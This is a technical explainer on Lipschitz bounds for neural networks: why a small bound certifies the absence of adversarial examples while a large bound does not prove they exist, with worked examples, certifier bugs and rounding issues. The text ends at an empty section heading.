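# Lipschitz Bounds and Adversarial Examples: Why a Small Bound Rules Them Out and a Large Bound Does Not Show They Exist

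## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and the 2013 claim

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to one a neural network classifies correctly, but that the network puts in a different class. In the usual illustration, someone alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network's answer changes from "dog" to "ostrich". A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. It is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) dates his first use of the condition to an 1864 study of Fourier series.

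Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In a short section on the stability of networks, they also stated that a small enough Lipschitz bound rules out adversarial examples, but that a network with a large bound may or may not have them.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.8 for "dog" and −0.4 for "car", the classifier chooses "cat" with a margin of 0.3. With two classes, a single score is enough. Its sign gives the decision and its absolute value is the margin, so a score of −0.7 means the negative class with a margin of 0.7. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) instead defines the margin as the score of the true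 class minus the highest score among the others. This gives the same number for a correctly classified input and is never positive for a misclassified one.

"Very close" depends on how distance is measured, and the literature mostly uses two norms. The l2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. A change of (0.3, −0.4) therefore has l2 norm 0.5 and l-infinity norm 0.4. The two norms can differ much more on images. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and a change of 0.01 in every pixel has l-infinity norm 0.01 but l2 norm 0.28. The ball of radius r around an input is the set of all inputs within distance r of it in the chosen norm.

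Given a correctly classified input, a norm, and a radius, an adversarial example is a second input that lies within that radius of the first and gets a different class. Suppose a network flags fever whenever a thermometer reading exceeds 38.0 degrees. It correctly flags a feverish patient's reading of 38.03 but does not flag 37.98, which is 0.05 away. The reading 37.98 is an adversarial example if the radius is 0.1, but there are none around 38.03 if the radius is 0.01. The radius must therefore be fixed before we can say whether the network has adversarial examples.

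### Constants and bounds

Most of the networks in this literature alternate two operations. The first, a linear step, multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. The second, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

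‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

For a function of one number whose graph consists of straight pieces, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope, up or down, so 3x + 5 has constant 3. The constant depends on the norm used to measure input changes. The sum x₁ + x₂ has constant √2, about 1.41, under l2 and 2 under l-infinity. "The Lipschitz constant of a classifier" means that of its scores. As Brau and colleagues point out, the predicted class has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps when the input crosses a decision boundary.

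A Lipschitz bound is any number that is provably at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. For 3x + 5, the numbers 3, 10 and 1,000 all qualify. The bound 3 is tight and 1,000 is loose. Someone who knew only the bound of 1,000 could not tell whether the function was steep or nearly flat.

Writers do not use the two terms consistently. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, reserve "the Lipschitz constant" for the smallest value and call anything larger an upper bound, but they note that other authors use "a Lipschitz constant" for any number that satisfies the inequality. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, use the term in this broader sense and call the smallest value the "minimal" constant. The broader usage is harmless in a proof that needs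 only an upper bound, but it makes a sentence like "this network has a large Lipschitz constant" ambiguous, because the network may be steep or the calculation may just be crude.

One can also restrict the function to a region, usually a ball around one input, and take the constant there. This local Lipschitz constant never exceeds the global one and may be far smaller. ReLU has constant 1 over all numbers and constant 0 over the negative ones. (Avant and Morgansen use a variant that compares each point of the region only with one fixed point, the input under study.)

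The exact Lipschitz constant of a network is very hard to compute. Avant and Morgansen cite one exact method, based on mixed-integer programming, but note that it works only for very small networks. For a large image classifier, researchers have to use a bound instead, because it takes less computation.

### The 2013 calculation

Szegedy and colleagues bound each layer of a network separately, then multiply the bounds. A change of length ‖r‖ in the input changes the first layer's output by at most L₁ · ‖r‖. The second layer takes that output as its input and multiplies the change by at most L₂, and so on for later layers. After K layers, the change is at most ‖r‖ times the product bound, L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K. For example, two layers with bounds 3 and 2 have a product bound of 6.

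It remains to bound a single ReLU layer, which turns x into max(0, Wx + b), with W the weight matrix and b the bias. Shift the input by r. Before the ReLU, the layer's value moves from Wx + b to Wx + Wr + b. The bias cancels in the difference, which is just Wr. The ReLU cannot enlarge this difference in any coordinate: 5 and 2 stay 3 apart, 5 and −2 start 7 apart and end 5 apart, and −5 and −2 end up equal. So

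‖max(0, W(x + r) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖r‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, meaning the largest factor by which W stretches any vector in the l2 norm. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has ‖W‖ = 3. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ‖W‖. It can be smaller, since the ReLU may erase part of the very change that W stretched most.

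Convolutional layers, which slide the same small filters across an image, are also linear steps, so the same argument covers them. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest singular value of these layers from the Fourier transforms of the filters. They applied this method to AlexNet, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input. The first two columns below give their figures, and the third gives the product.

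| Layer | Lipschitz bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | about 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | about 15,900 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | about 49,500 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | about 198,000 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | about 793,000 |

The largest factor for any single layer is 11, but the product of all the factors is about 790,000. Under this bound, an input change of l2 length 0.01 could move AlexNet's vector of scores by as much as 7,900. A bound this large can support a guarantee only for very small input changes. Tsuzuku and colleagues remark that, even on small networks, certificates from this early work covered only changes far smaller than the step to which image files round brightness.

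The figure of 790,000 leaves out two kinds of layer. AlexNet's contrast-normalization layers, which rescale activity according to its strength, contribute factors of their own. Its max-pooling layers slide a window across their input and keep the largest value at each position. Szegedy and colleagues gave max pooling a factor of 1, reasoning that it only selects coordinates. Avant and Morgansen show that this holds only if the windows do not overlap. When a 3 × 3 window moves two pixels at a time, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows. Raising that pixel by 1 then raises four outputs by 1 each, a change of l2 length √4 = 2. In general, the constant is the square root of the largest number of windows that share a pixel. AlexNet has three such pooling layers, which together multiply the product by 8, to about 6.3 million.

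The correction hardly matters when the number is already enormous, but it would matter a great deal for a small one, because a product that omits a necessary factor is not a Lipschitz bound and cannot support a guarantee.

Szegedy and colleagues stressed that the values in their table were upper bounds, and warned that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples". Small bounds, they added, do guarantee that none can appear, which takes only a few lines to prove. They therefore suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training. They claimed only that the large values in the table were consistent with the adversarial examples they had already found. They were right to claim no more, because the same eight values would have been equally consistent with finding none.

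The evidence that adversarial examples exist came from a different part of the paper, which used an optimization search to find small changes that push an image into a chosen wrong class. Each success proves that adversarial examples exist because it is one. On MNIST, one network misclassified every altered digit, although the typical change per pixel was only 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an l2 length of about 1.8). The same network classified about half the digits correctly under larger random noise. None of these results depends on a Lipschitz bound.

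One early reader kept the two parts of the paper separate, which others have not always done. The slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014), treat the Lipschitz analysis as a proposed explanation of how such errors are possible, and reject it as "not very persuasive" for two reasons. The method yields only an upper bound, and the Lipschitz constant is a global property while the errors occur near particular images. A better calculation would address only the first objection, because even the exact global constant might reflect a steep stretch of the function far from any photograph.

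A current tutorial by Brau and colleagues reads the 2013 analysis more generously. It calls the analysis a preliminary explanation and says the large bounds explain why two nearly identical images can get very different scores. That claim is too strong, because a large bound allows such a difference but does not show that one exists. The tutorial itself later describes the product of layer constants as typically "overly pessimistic".

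### The absolute-value network

On AlexNet nobody can easily check how far the bound lies from the truth. A much smaller network makes the comparison possible. It is an adaptation of an example by Huster and colleagues, who use the plain function |x|. The input is a single number x. Two hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output adds them and subtracts 1:

score = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 = |x| − 1.

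For any nonzero x, exactly one hidden unit is active, and its output is |x|. At x = 3 the units output 3 and 0, and the score is 2. At x = −0.5 they output 0 and 0.5, and the score is −0.5. The score is negative between x = −1 and x = 1 and positive outside that interval, so the decision changes only at those two points.

The graph of |x| − 1 is a V with slopes −1 and 1, so the network's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Its product bound is 2 in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. The extra factor of two comes from bounding each layer separately.

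### Two opposite claims

Take a correctly classified input x and the ball of radius r around it. There are two things one might want to prove.

- Absence: for every x′ in the ball, the network gives x′ the same class as x. In words, no input in this ball changes the decision.
- Existence: there is an x′ in the ball to which the network gives a different class. In words, some input in this ball changes the decision.

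Tsuzuku and colleagues use the existence claim to define an adversarial perturbation and the absence claim to state the goal of a defense. Each claim is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true for any given network, input and radius. In the absolute-value network, the absence claim is true around x = 3 with radius 1, because every number from 2 to 4 gets a positive score. The existence claim is true around x = 1.2 with radius 0.5, because 0.9 is within that radius and is classified differently from 1.2.

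Proving that a ball around an input contains no adversarial examples requires an argument that covers all of its infinitely many points. Even a million successful tests leave the rest of the ball unchecked. A Lipschitz bound can cover the whole ball because its inequality holds for every pair of inputs. Proving that an adversarial example exists requires a single point where the decision changes. A Lipschitz bound does not help here, because it gives only the most the score can change, and the proof must show that the score somewhere changes by at least enough to alter the decision.

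A bound that is too large to rule out adversarial examples therefore leaves open whether any exist. Brau and colleagues allow for this by defining a verifier as a program that takes a network, an input x and a radius, and either proves that there are no adversarial examples within that radius of x or returns "unknown". They call a verifier complete only if it produces a counterexample whenever an adversarial example exists. They also caution that the absence of adversarial examples shows that the network's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is wrong about x, it stays wrong throughout the ball.

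## Why a small bound rules out adversarial examples

### The proof with two classes

Suppose a network outputs a single score, has a Lipschitz bound of 2, and correctly classifies an input x with a score of 3. The decision changes only if the score falls to zero or below, a drop of at least 3. The score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it stays positive for every input less than 1.5 away from x, and none of those inputs is an adversarial example.

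The general proof has the same two steps. Let f be the score, L a Lipschitz bound, and x′ any input closer to x than |f(x)|/L. Then

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ < |f(x)|.

The first inequality holds by the definition of a Lipschitz bound, and the second follows from the choice of x′. Changing a number by less than its absolute value does not change its sign, so x and x′ get the same class. Petersen and Zech (2025) give essentially this proof in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*.

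With two classes, then, the margin divided by L is a certified radius, meaning that moving the input by any smaller distance provably does not change the decision. Researchers call this guarantee for a particular input a certificate. At exactly that distance, the score may reach zero, which is a tie.

The proof works with any Lipschitz bound, because it uses L only as an upper limit. A looser bound gives a smaller radius. At x = 3, the absolute-value network has a score of 2. Its product bound of 2 gives a certified radius of 1, which covers the inputs between 2 and 4. Its true Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a radius of 2, which covers the inputs between 1 and 5. The decision changes at 1, so 2 is also the boundary distance, the distance from the input to the nearest point where the decision changes, and no correct certified radius can exceed it.

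The exact constant recovers the boundary distance here because the absolute value of this network's score happens to equal that distance at every x. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers. For other networks, the exact constant does not usually recover the distance.

The same inequality gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with a known adversarial example. If the score at x is 3 and an adversarial example lies 0.1 away, the constant must be at least 30. However, a large constant does not show that an adversarial example exists.

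### Several classes and the factor √2

With several classes, the network outputs a vector of scores, and L limits the l2 length of the change in that vector. A change to the input can close the margin by lowering the highest score and raising another class's score at the same time.

Say the winning score falls by a and a rival's score rises by b, so that the gap between them shrinks by a + b. Both changes are entries of a vector whose length is at most L · ‖δ‖, where δ is the change in the input, so a² + b² ≤ (L · ‖δ‖)². And since

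(a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²),

the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The worst case is a = b with every other score unchanged. Each rival starts at least one margin behind the winner, so none can overtake it while ‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin divided by √2 · L. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this result, which ties the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector to the absence of adversarial examples.

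With scores of 5, 2 and 1 and L = 2, the margin is 3 and the certified radius is 3/(2√2), about 1.06. An input change of that length can move the score vector by at most 2.12. The most damaging move of that size lowers the first score by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5, which leaves both at 3.5.

Dividing the margin by L alone can overstate how far the input can move without changing the decision. Consider a network whose input is one number t and whose two scores are 5 − √2·t and 2 + √2·t. Its Lipschitz constant L is 2, and at t = 0 the first class scores higher by a margin of 3. Dividing the margin by L gives 1.5, but the decision has already changed at t = 1.2, where the scores are about 3.30 and 3.70.

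The factor depends on the norm. For general lp norms, Brau and colleagues give a certified radius equal to the margin divided by L · 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lp norm raises the absolute values of the entries to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. (The l1 norm is the sum of absolute values, and l-infinity is the limiting case.) The table shows where the factor comes from when the score vector moves by at most R.

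| Norm | Limit on a and b | Largest possible a + b | Radius if margin = 3 and L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | a + b ≤ R | R | 1.5 |
| l2 | a² + b² ≤ R² | √2 · R | about 1.06 |
| l-infinity | a ≤ R and b ≤ R | 2R | 0.75 |

The last column assumes that L is 2 in every norm, but a real network's L usually differs between norms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also defines constants that measure the input in one norm and the output in another. The factor then depends only on the output norm, because it comes entirely from how the scores can move.

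Bounding the difference between two scores directly avoids the factor. A difference is a single number, so the two-class proof applies to it. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses this approach and presents its guarantees for individual inputs as the first formal ones. For each rival class, it divides the winner's lead by the steepest slope of that lead within a ball around x (a local Lipschitz constant). The certified radius is the smallest result over all rivals, capped at the radius of the ball. The proof adds up the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ. If two scores rise together, their common slope cancels in the difference and does not reduce the certified radius.

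If we measure the input change in the lp norm, we measure the slope in the lq norm, with the same q as above. Suppose the winner leads its only rival by 3x₁ + 4x₂, which is 5 at the input (1, 0.5). Under l2, the slope's norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the radius is 5/5 = 1. Under l-infinity, an attacker can lower both coordinates by the full radius, so the slope's norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the radius is 5/7, about 0.71. Lowering both coordinates by 5/7 brings the lead to exactly zero. Hein and Andriushchenko show that their formula gives the exact distance to the boundary for linear classifiers.

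The last layer of a deep network is normally linear, which makes the difference between two class scores easy to bound. Let w_c and w_j be the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the scores of classes c and j, and let L′ be a Lipschitz bound for all the earlier layers. A perturbation δ then changes the difference between the two scores by at most L′ · ‖w_c − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this bound in their experiments. The resulting radius is never smaller than the one the √2 formula gives with the product bound, because ‖w_c − w_j‖ is at most √2 times the largest singular value of the last layer.

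### Small compared with the margin

A small Lipschitz bound L guarantees little unless the margin is large relative to L. If we divide all the network's scores by 1,000, scores of 5, 2 and 1 become 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001. The Lipschitz bound falls from 2 to 0.002 and the margin from 3 to 0.003, so the certified radius is still 1.06. The network also makes the same decision as before for every input.

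The same trick works on AlexNet. If it classified a photograph with a margin of 10, its product bound of about 793,000 would give a certified radius of roughly 0.000009. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by a million would reduce the bound to 0.79 and the margin to 0.00001, but the radius and every adversarial example would stay the same. Changing the units of the input has a similar effect. Storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusting the first layer to match, makes L 255 times smaller and every distance 255 times larger.

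A training method that penalizes only the bound can lower it by shrinking the scores, without making the classifier more robust, so later methods also train for large margins.

Petersen and Zech mention a more serious criticism, that requiring a small Lipschitz constant might prevent a network from performing its task. There is no such conflict on the training data. Suppose the closest two training inputs of different classes are 4 apart. A function that equals +1 on one class and −1 on the other must change by 2 over that distance, and a Lipschitz constant of 2/4 = 0.5 is enough. The margin at each training input is 1, so the certified radius is 1/0.5 = 2, half the distance between the closest pair. Petersen and Zech prove that a ReLU network with these properties exists if no input appears under both labels. For m training inputs with d coordinates each, its width grows in proportion to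 d · m and its depth only with the logarithm of m. The theorem does not show that ordinary training would produce this network, or that the network would classify new inputs well.

### One norm and one radius

A certificate covers a ball in one norm and proves nothing about changes outside that ball. This matters most when the attacker is limited in a different norm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) work out the conversion in *Position*. An l2 certificate of radius r also covers every change of l1 norm below r, because the l2 norm of a change never exceeds its l1 norm. But it covers l-infinity changes only up to r/√d, because a change of size s in each of d coordinates has l2 norm s · √d.

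An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an l2 radius of 1 covers l-infinity changes up to 1/28, about 0.036. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the same radius covers changes only up to 0.0026. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.0039, so the certificate doesn't cover changing every number by one step, which no viewer would notice. Changes outside the radius may or may not include an adversarial example, and Cullen and colleagues call them potential attacks.

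Moving an object slightly within an image often makes a large change in the l2 and l-infinity norms. If a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 16 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, sixteen pixels turn black and sixteen turn white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this change has l2 norm √32, about 5.7, and l-infinity norm 1, the largest possible. A certificate with an l2 radius of 1 or 2 does not cover it. Rotations cause the same problem, as does a sticker that turns a 5 × 5 patch of black pixels white, a change with l2 norm 5.

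Text has no obvious counterpart to a pixel change. Replacing one word with a synonym is a small edit to a reader, but it may greatly change the numbers that represent the text. Cullen and colleagues point to certificates for sequences, which measure a change by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions and need a different proof.

### Stable but wrong

A stable answer can still be wrong. The extreme case is a network that gives the same output for every input. Its Lipschitz constant is zero and its certified radius is infinite at every input, but it misclassifies every input that doesn't belong to the one class it predicts.

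Errors of this kind can also arise around correctly classified inputs. Suppose the true class is positive when |x| is greater than 2 and negative when it is smaller. The absolute-value network, which switches at 1 instead of 2, classifies x = 3 correctly, and its true Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of 2 there. The input 1.5 lies inside that radius, so the certificate guarantees that the network classifies it as positive, even though its true class is negative.

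If the certified radius around a correctly classified input reaches an input of a different true class, the network must misclassify the second input, because its answer stays the same within that radius. Researchers call this failure excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied it as the counterpart of the ordinary adversarial example, in which the network's answer changes even though the true class does not. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to the distance at which the true class changes.

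Whatever its architecture or training, a network cannot be stable at a large radius around images it puts in different classes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a gray image with every pixel at 0.5 is within l-infinity distance 0.5 of every possible image. The network has to put that gray image in some class, so it cannot be stable within 0.5 of both a photograph it labels "dog" and one it labels "cat".

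Petersen and Zech build the distinction into their definition, which counts a nearby input as adversarial only if it has the same true class as the original and the network gives a different answer. The Lipschitz proof still works under this definition because it excludes every change of answer, including these. The definition does not cover inputs where the answer should have changed. Ideally, the network's decision would change exactly where the true class does. Hein and Andriushchenko report that their training method came closer to this, because the changes needed to alter some decisions became so large that the true class changed as well.

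Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class provably stays the same within a stated radius. This excludes the constant network's wrong answers, but it uses the true class only at the test input itself. In the example above, x = 3 would still count as a success at radius 1.8, although the network is certainly wrong at some inputs within that radius, such as 1.5.

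### Certificates and rounding errors

The proof treats scores as exact real numbers. Computers normally store them in floating-point formats, which round to a fixed number of significant digits (about seven decimal digits in the common 32-bit format, float32). If rounding changes a score from slightly above zero to slightly below, the deployed network makes a decision that the proof excluded.

A larger L would not fix this. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the network as the computer runs it is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount between two arbitrarily close inputs.

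Jia and Rinard exploited rounding to find misclassified inputs close to ones that a complete verifier had declared safe. Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, extended the attack to linear classifiers, for which the exact certified radius is available, and to a neural network with a deliberately conservative radius from a prominent verifier. Their lenient count of successes accepted a change if its computed length fell inside the certified radius, while their strict count required its true length to do so. The strict count was lower but still above zero, and even one success violates the guarantee. Their remedy is rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval wide enough to contain the exact value.

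Certifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines an earlier Lipschitz-based certifier by Leino and colleagues. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with no special training for robustness, halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, and repeated this many times. These changes cancel, so the network's behavior stays the same. But the certifier began to compute a Lipschitz bound that was far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58, yet Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

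They found a second error in how the program handled ties. It certified any output whose scores were all equal, even though the margin there, and therefore the certified radius, is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero and obtain a certificate for any radius. A third error came from rounding, which reduced the Lipschitz bounds of networks with very small weights to zero.

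The method for computing singular values was unsound as well. Power iteration applies a matrix to a vector repeatedly and measures how much the vector stretches. No vector stretches by more than the largest singular value, so the estimate approaches that value from below, and an estimate that is too low is not a Lipschitz bound. Tobler and colleagues switched to Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code itself, not only the mathematics behind it, never certifies an unstable input. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding.

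That proof still assumes that the network computes exactly. Murray, a coauthor of the proof, later tested whether this matters in practice by looking for pairs of inputs that were certified as safe but that the float32 network classified differently. He found 30 for each of three image classifiers before stopping. The inputs in each pair were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 apart, far too close to matter in use. He then searched around ordinary test images at the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), allowing only images with normal pixel values, and found no failures. This does not prove that none exist, but there is a good reason for the result. To cause a failure, the rounding errors would have to exceed the amount by which the bound overestimates the change in the score, plus any margin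 the image had to spare.

Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large enough to cause false certificates. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and had the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost completely cancel, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same because it does not depend on biases. In float32, neighboring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to a million and then subtracting the million leaves zero. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and the verified certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those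 issued). These counts are minimums, because the search can miss cases.

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz bound of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. In outline, if rounding shifts the computed margin by at most D anywhere in the ball of radius r, a two-class certificate requires a computed margin above L · r + 2D, with one D for the original input and one for the altered input. The difficult part is proving that a value of D holds throughout the ball and that no number in the calculation grows too large for the format. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and took only milliseconds per input. Certified accuracy fell only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof checker has verified the theory, apart from some standard facts about matrices that it takes as axioms. The Python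 program that applies the theory has not been verified, so it could still contain the sort of coding error that Tobler and colleagues found.

Rounding therefore leaves a gap in the proof, but the gap has no known practical consequence for an honestly trained network at the usual radii. It is a real danger when the weights come from an untrusted source.

### What certificates are worth for security

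Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers now present them, may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their central point is that an altered input can have a certificate too. Suppose a user submits 1.2 to the absolute-value network, which would correctly classify it as positive, but an attacker changes it to 0.5 before it reaches the network. The network classifies 0.5 as negative, with a certified radius of 0.5. An operator who sees only the altered input then has a valid certificate for an answer that is wrong for the input the user submitted.

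The example is less damaging than it looks, because the attacker moved the input by 0.7, which is more than the certified radius of 0.5. If the original input had been within 0.5 of the altered one, the network would have given both the same class and the attack would have failed. A certificate on a received input therefore shows that nobody changed the network's answer by altering the input by less than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is fixed against an attacker who is known to stay within the radius. Their objection applies when nobody can guarantee that limit, and real attackers have no reason to respect it. They add that current radii are often too small to rule out even imperceptible changes.

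They also warn that certificates can help an attacker learn which region around an input is not worth searching, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This is sensible when outsiders can only query the network. Hiding the certificates achieves little once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can then compute the scores and the Lipschitz bound and work out the radius from them.

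Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) made the best case for certification two years earlier, in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They treat stability under small $\ell_p$ changes as a minimum requirement for using a network where security matters, so a network whose answer flips when pixels change imperceptibly is unfit for such use even if it withstands rotations and stickers. They note that certification has progressed from toy problems to ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and that evidence is growing that it has benefits unrelated to robustness.

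This argument holds against most of what Cullen and colleagues say, because a minimum requirement can be worth checking even if a system that meets it is still insecure. They consider a similar reply, that any improvement is better than none, and concede that it is true. But they answer that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other protections and leave a system worse off overall. That is a prediction about people, which no theorem about Lipschitz constants can settle, and they call for research on how such wording affects what users expect.

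## Why a large bound does not show that they exist

At x = 3, the product bound of the absolute-value network certifies a radius of 1. The nearest change of decision is 2 away, so there is no adversarial example within a radius of 1.5, even though the bound does not certify that radius. Treating the missing certificate as evidence of an adversarial example confuses the guarantee that small bounds rule out adversarial examples with its converse, that large bounds imply them.

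The argument from large layer norms to adversarial examples rests on three inferences, and all three fail. Liang and Huang (2020) set them out in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*. The first goes from large norms in the separate layers to a large Lipschitz constant for the network, the second from that constant to a steep function near the inputs of interest, and the third from steepness to a changed prediction there. Liang and Huang dispute the first two. A network with one input is enough to refute each of the three.

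### The constant may be far below the bound

The absolute-value network contains a block of two ReLU units that turns x into |x|. Feeding |x| into a second such block returns |x| again, so a chain of k blocks followed by the subtraction of 1 still computes |x| − 1. But each block contributes a factor of 2 to the product bound, which grows to 2^k. (Merging the neighboring linear steps of two blocks into one matrix does not help, because the merged matrix has norm 2.)

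| Blocks | Product bound | True constant | Certified radius at x = 3 | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | about 0.002 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | about 0.000002 | 2 |

With ten blocks, the certified radius is 2/1024. With twenty, the bound exceeds AlexNet's bound of about 793,000, although the network still computes the same function and has the same adversarial examples.

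Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in all its layers and a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, take the score 1 + M · ReLU(−M · ReLU(M · x)) with M > 0. The inner ReLU never outputs a negative number, so multiplying by −M gives zero or less, and the outer ReLU turns that into zero. The score is therefore 1 for every input, and the decision never changes. With M = 100, the product bound is a million, while the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

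### The steep part may lie elsewhere

Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not show that adversarial examples exist, because it measures the function's steepest slope without showing where that slope occurs. Suppose we add 999 · ReLU(x − 100) to the score |x| − 1. Beyond x = 100, the score now rises 1,000 times as fast, so the exact constant is 1,000. But the score is unchanged up to x = 100, and beyond that it was already positive and stays positive.

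The steep part can even lie right at the decision boundary without moving it. Let clip(s, −0.01, 0.01) leave s unchanged between −0.01 and 0.01 and replace any other value with the nearer end of that range. Now replace a score s with

s + 999 · clip(s, −0.01, 0.01).

The added term always has the same sign as s, so no input changes class. But when s is between −0.01 and 0.01, the new score changes 1,000 times as fast as the old one. For the absolute-value network, the exact Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 1,000. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the new score, because clip(s, −c, c) equals ReLU(s + c) − ReLU(s − c) − c.

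The score x² − 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant, since its slope 2x grows without limit. It is still negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside that interval, like |x| − 1.

| Score | Exact constant | Score at x = 3 | Radius from the exact constant | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value network | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With the extra slope beyond 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 2 |
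| With the clipped term | 1,000 | 11.99 | about 0.012 | 2 |
| x² − 1 | none | 8 | none | 2 |

All four scores give every input the same class, so they have the same adversarial examples. The Lipschitz constant is a property of the score, and many scores can produce the same decisions. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that any two-class classifier has the same decisions as some score with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, provided that no input of one class is a limit of inputs of the other. Even a classifier with many adversarial examples can therefore have a 1-Lipschitz score. The guarantee for small bounds still holds, because the margin of that score is small wherever an adversarial example is close.

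A local Lipschitz constant removes much of the difficulty in these examples. The score with the clipped term has a slope of 1 within 1.99 of x = 3, so the local constant certifies the full 1.99. The score x² − 1 has no finite global constant, but a local constant still gives a useful certificate. The slope is at most 8 within a radius of 1 of x = 3, and the score at x = 3 is also 8, so the certified radius is 8/8 = 1.

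*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes the extreme case, a network function that splits the space in two with a hyperplane. The function's output jumps at the hyperplane, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant there, but the function is perfectly stable farther away.

Trained networks can have a milder version of this pattern. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a ReLU classifier with two inputs, trained until it made no errors on its training data. The lower and upper estimates of its Lipschitz constant were about 136 and 389. A dense sample of a million points showed that the function was steepest near the decision boundary. Classification training encourages this because it rewards scores that differ strongly between the classes. This steepness does not show how close the boundary comes to a particular input.

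Liang and Huang prove that, for networks with many inputs, if inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant and still classify correctly throughout the ball of radius ε around every input. The theorem covers ReLU and nearly every other activation function in use, but it does not show that training finds such networks. Liang and Huang conclude that the local constant around the data is what matters.

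### Steepness need not change the decision

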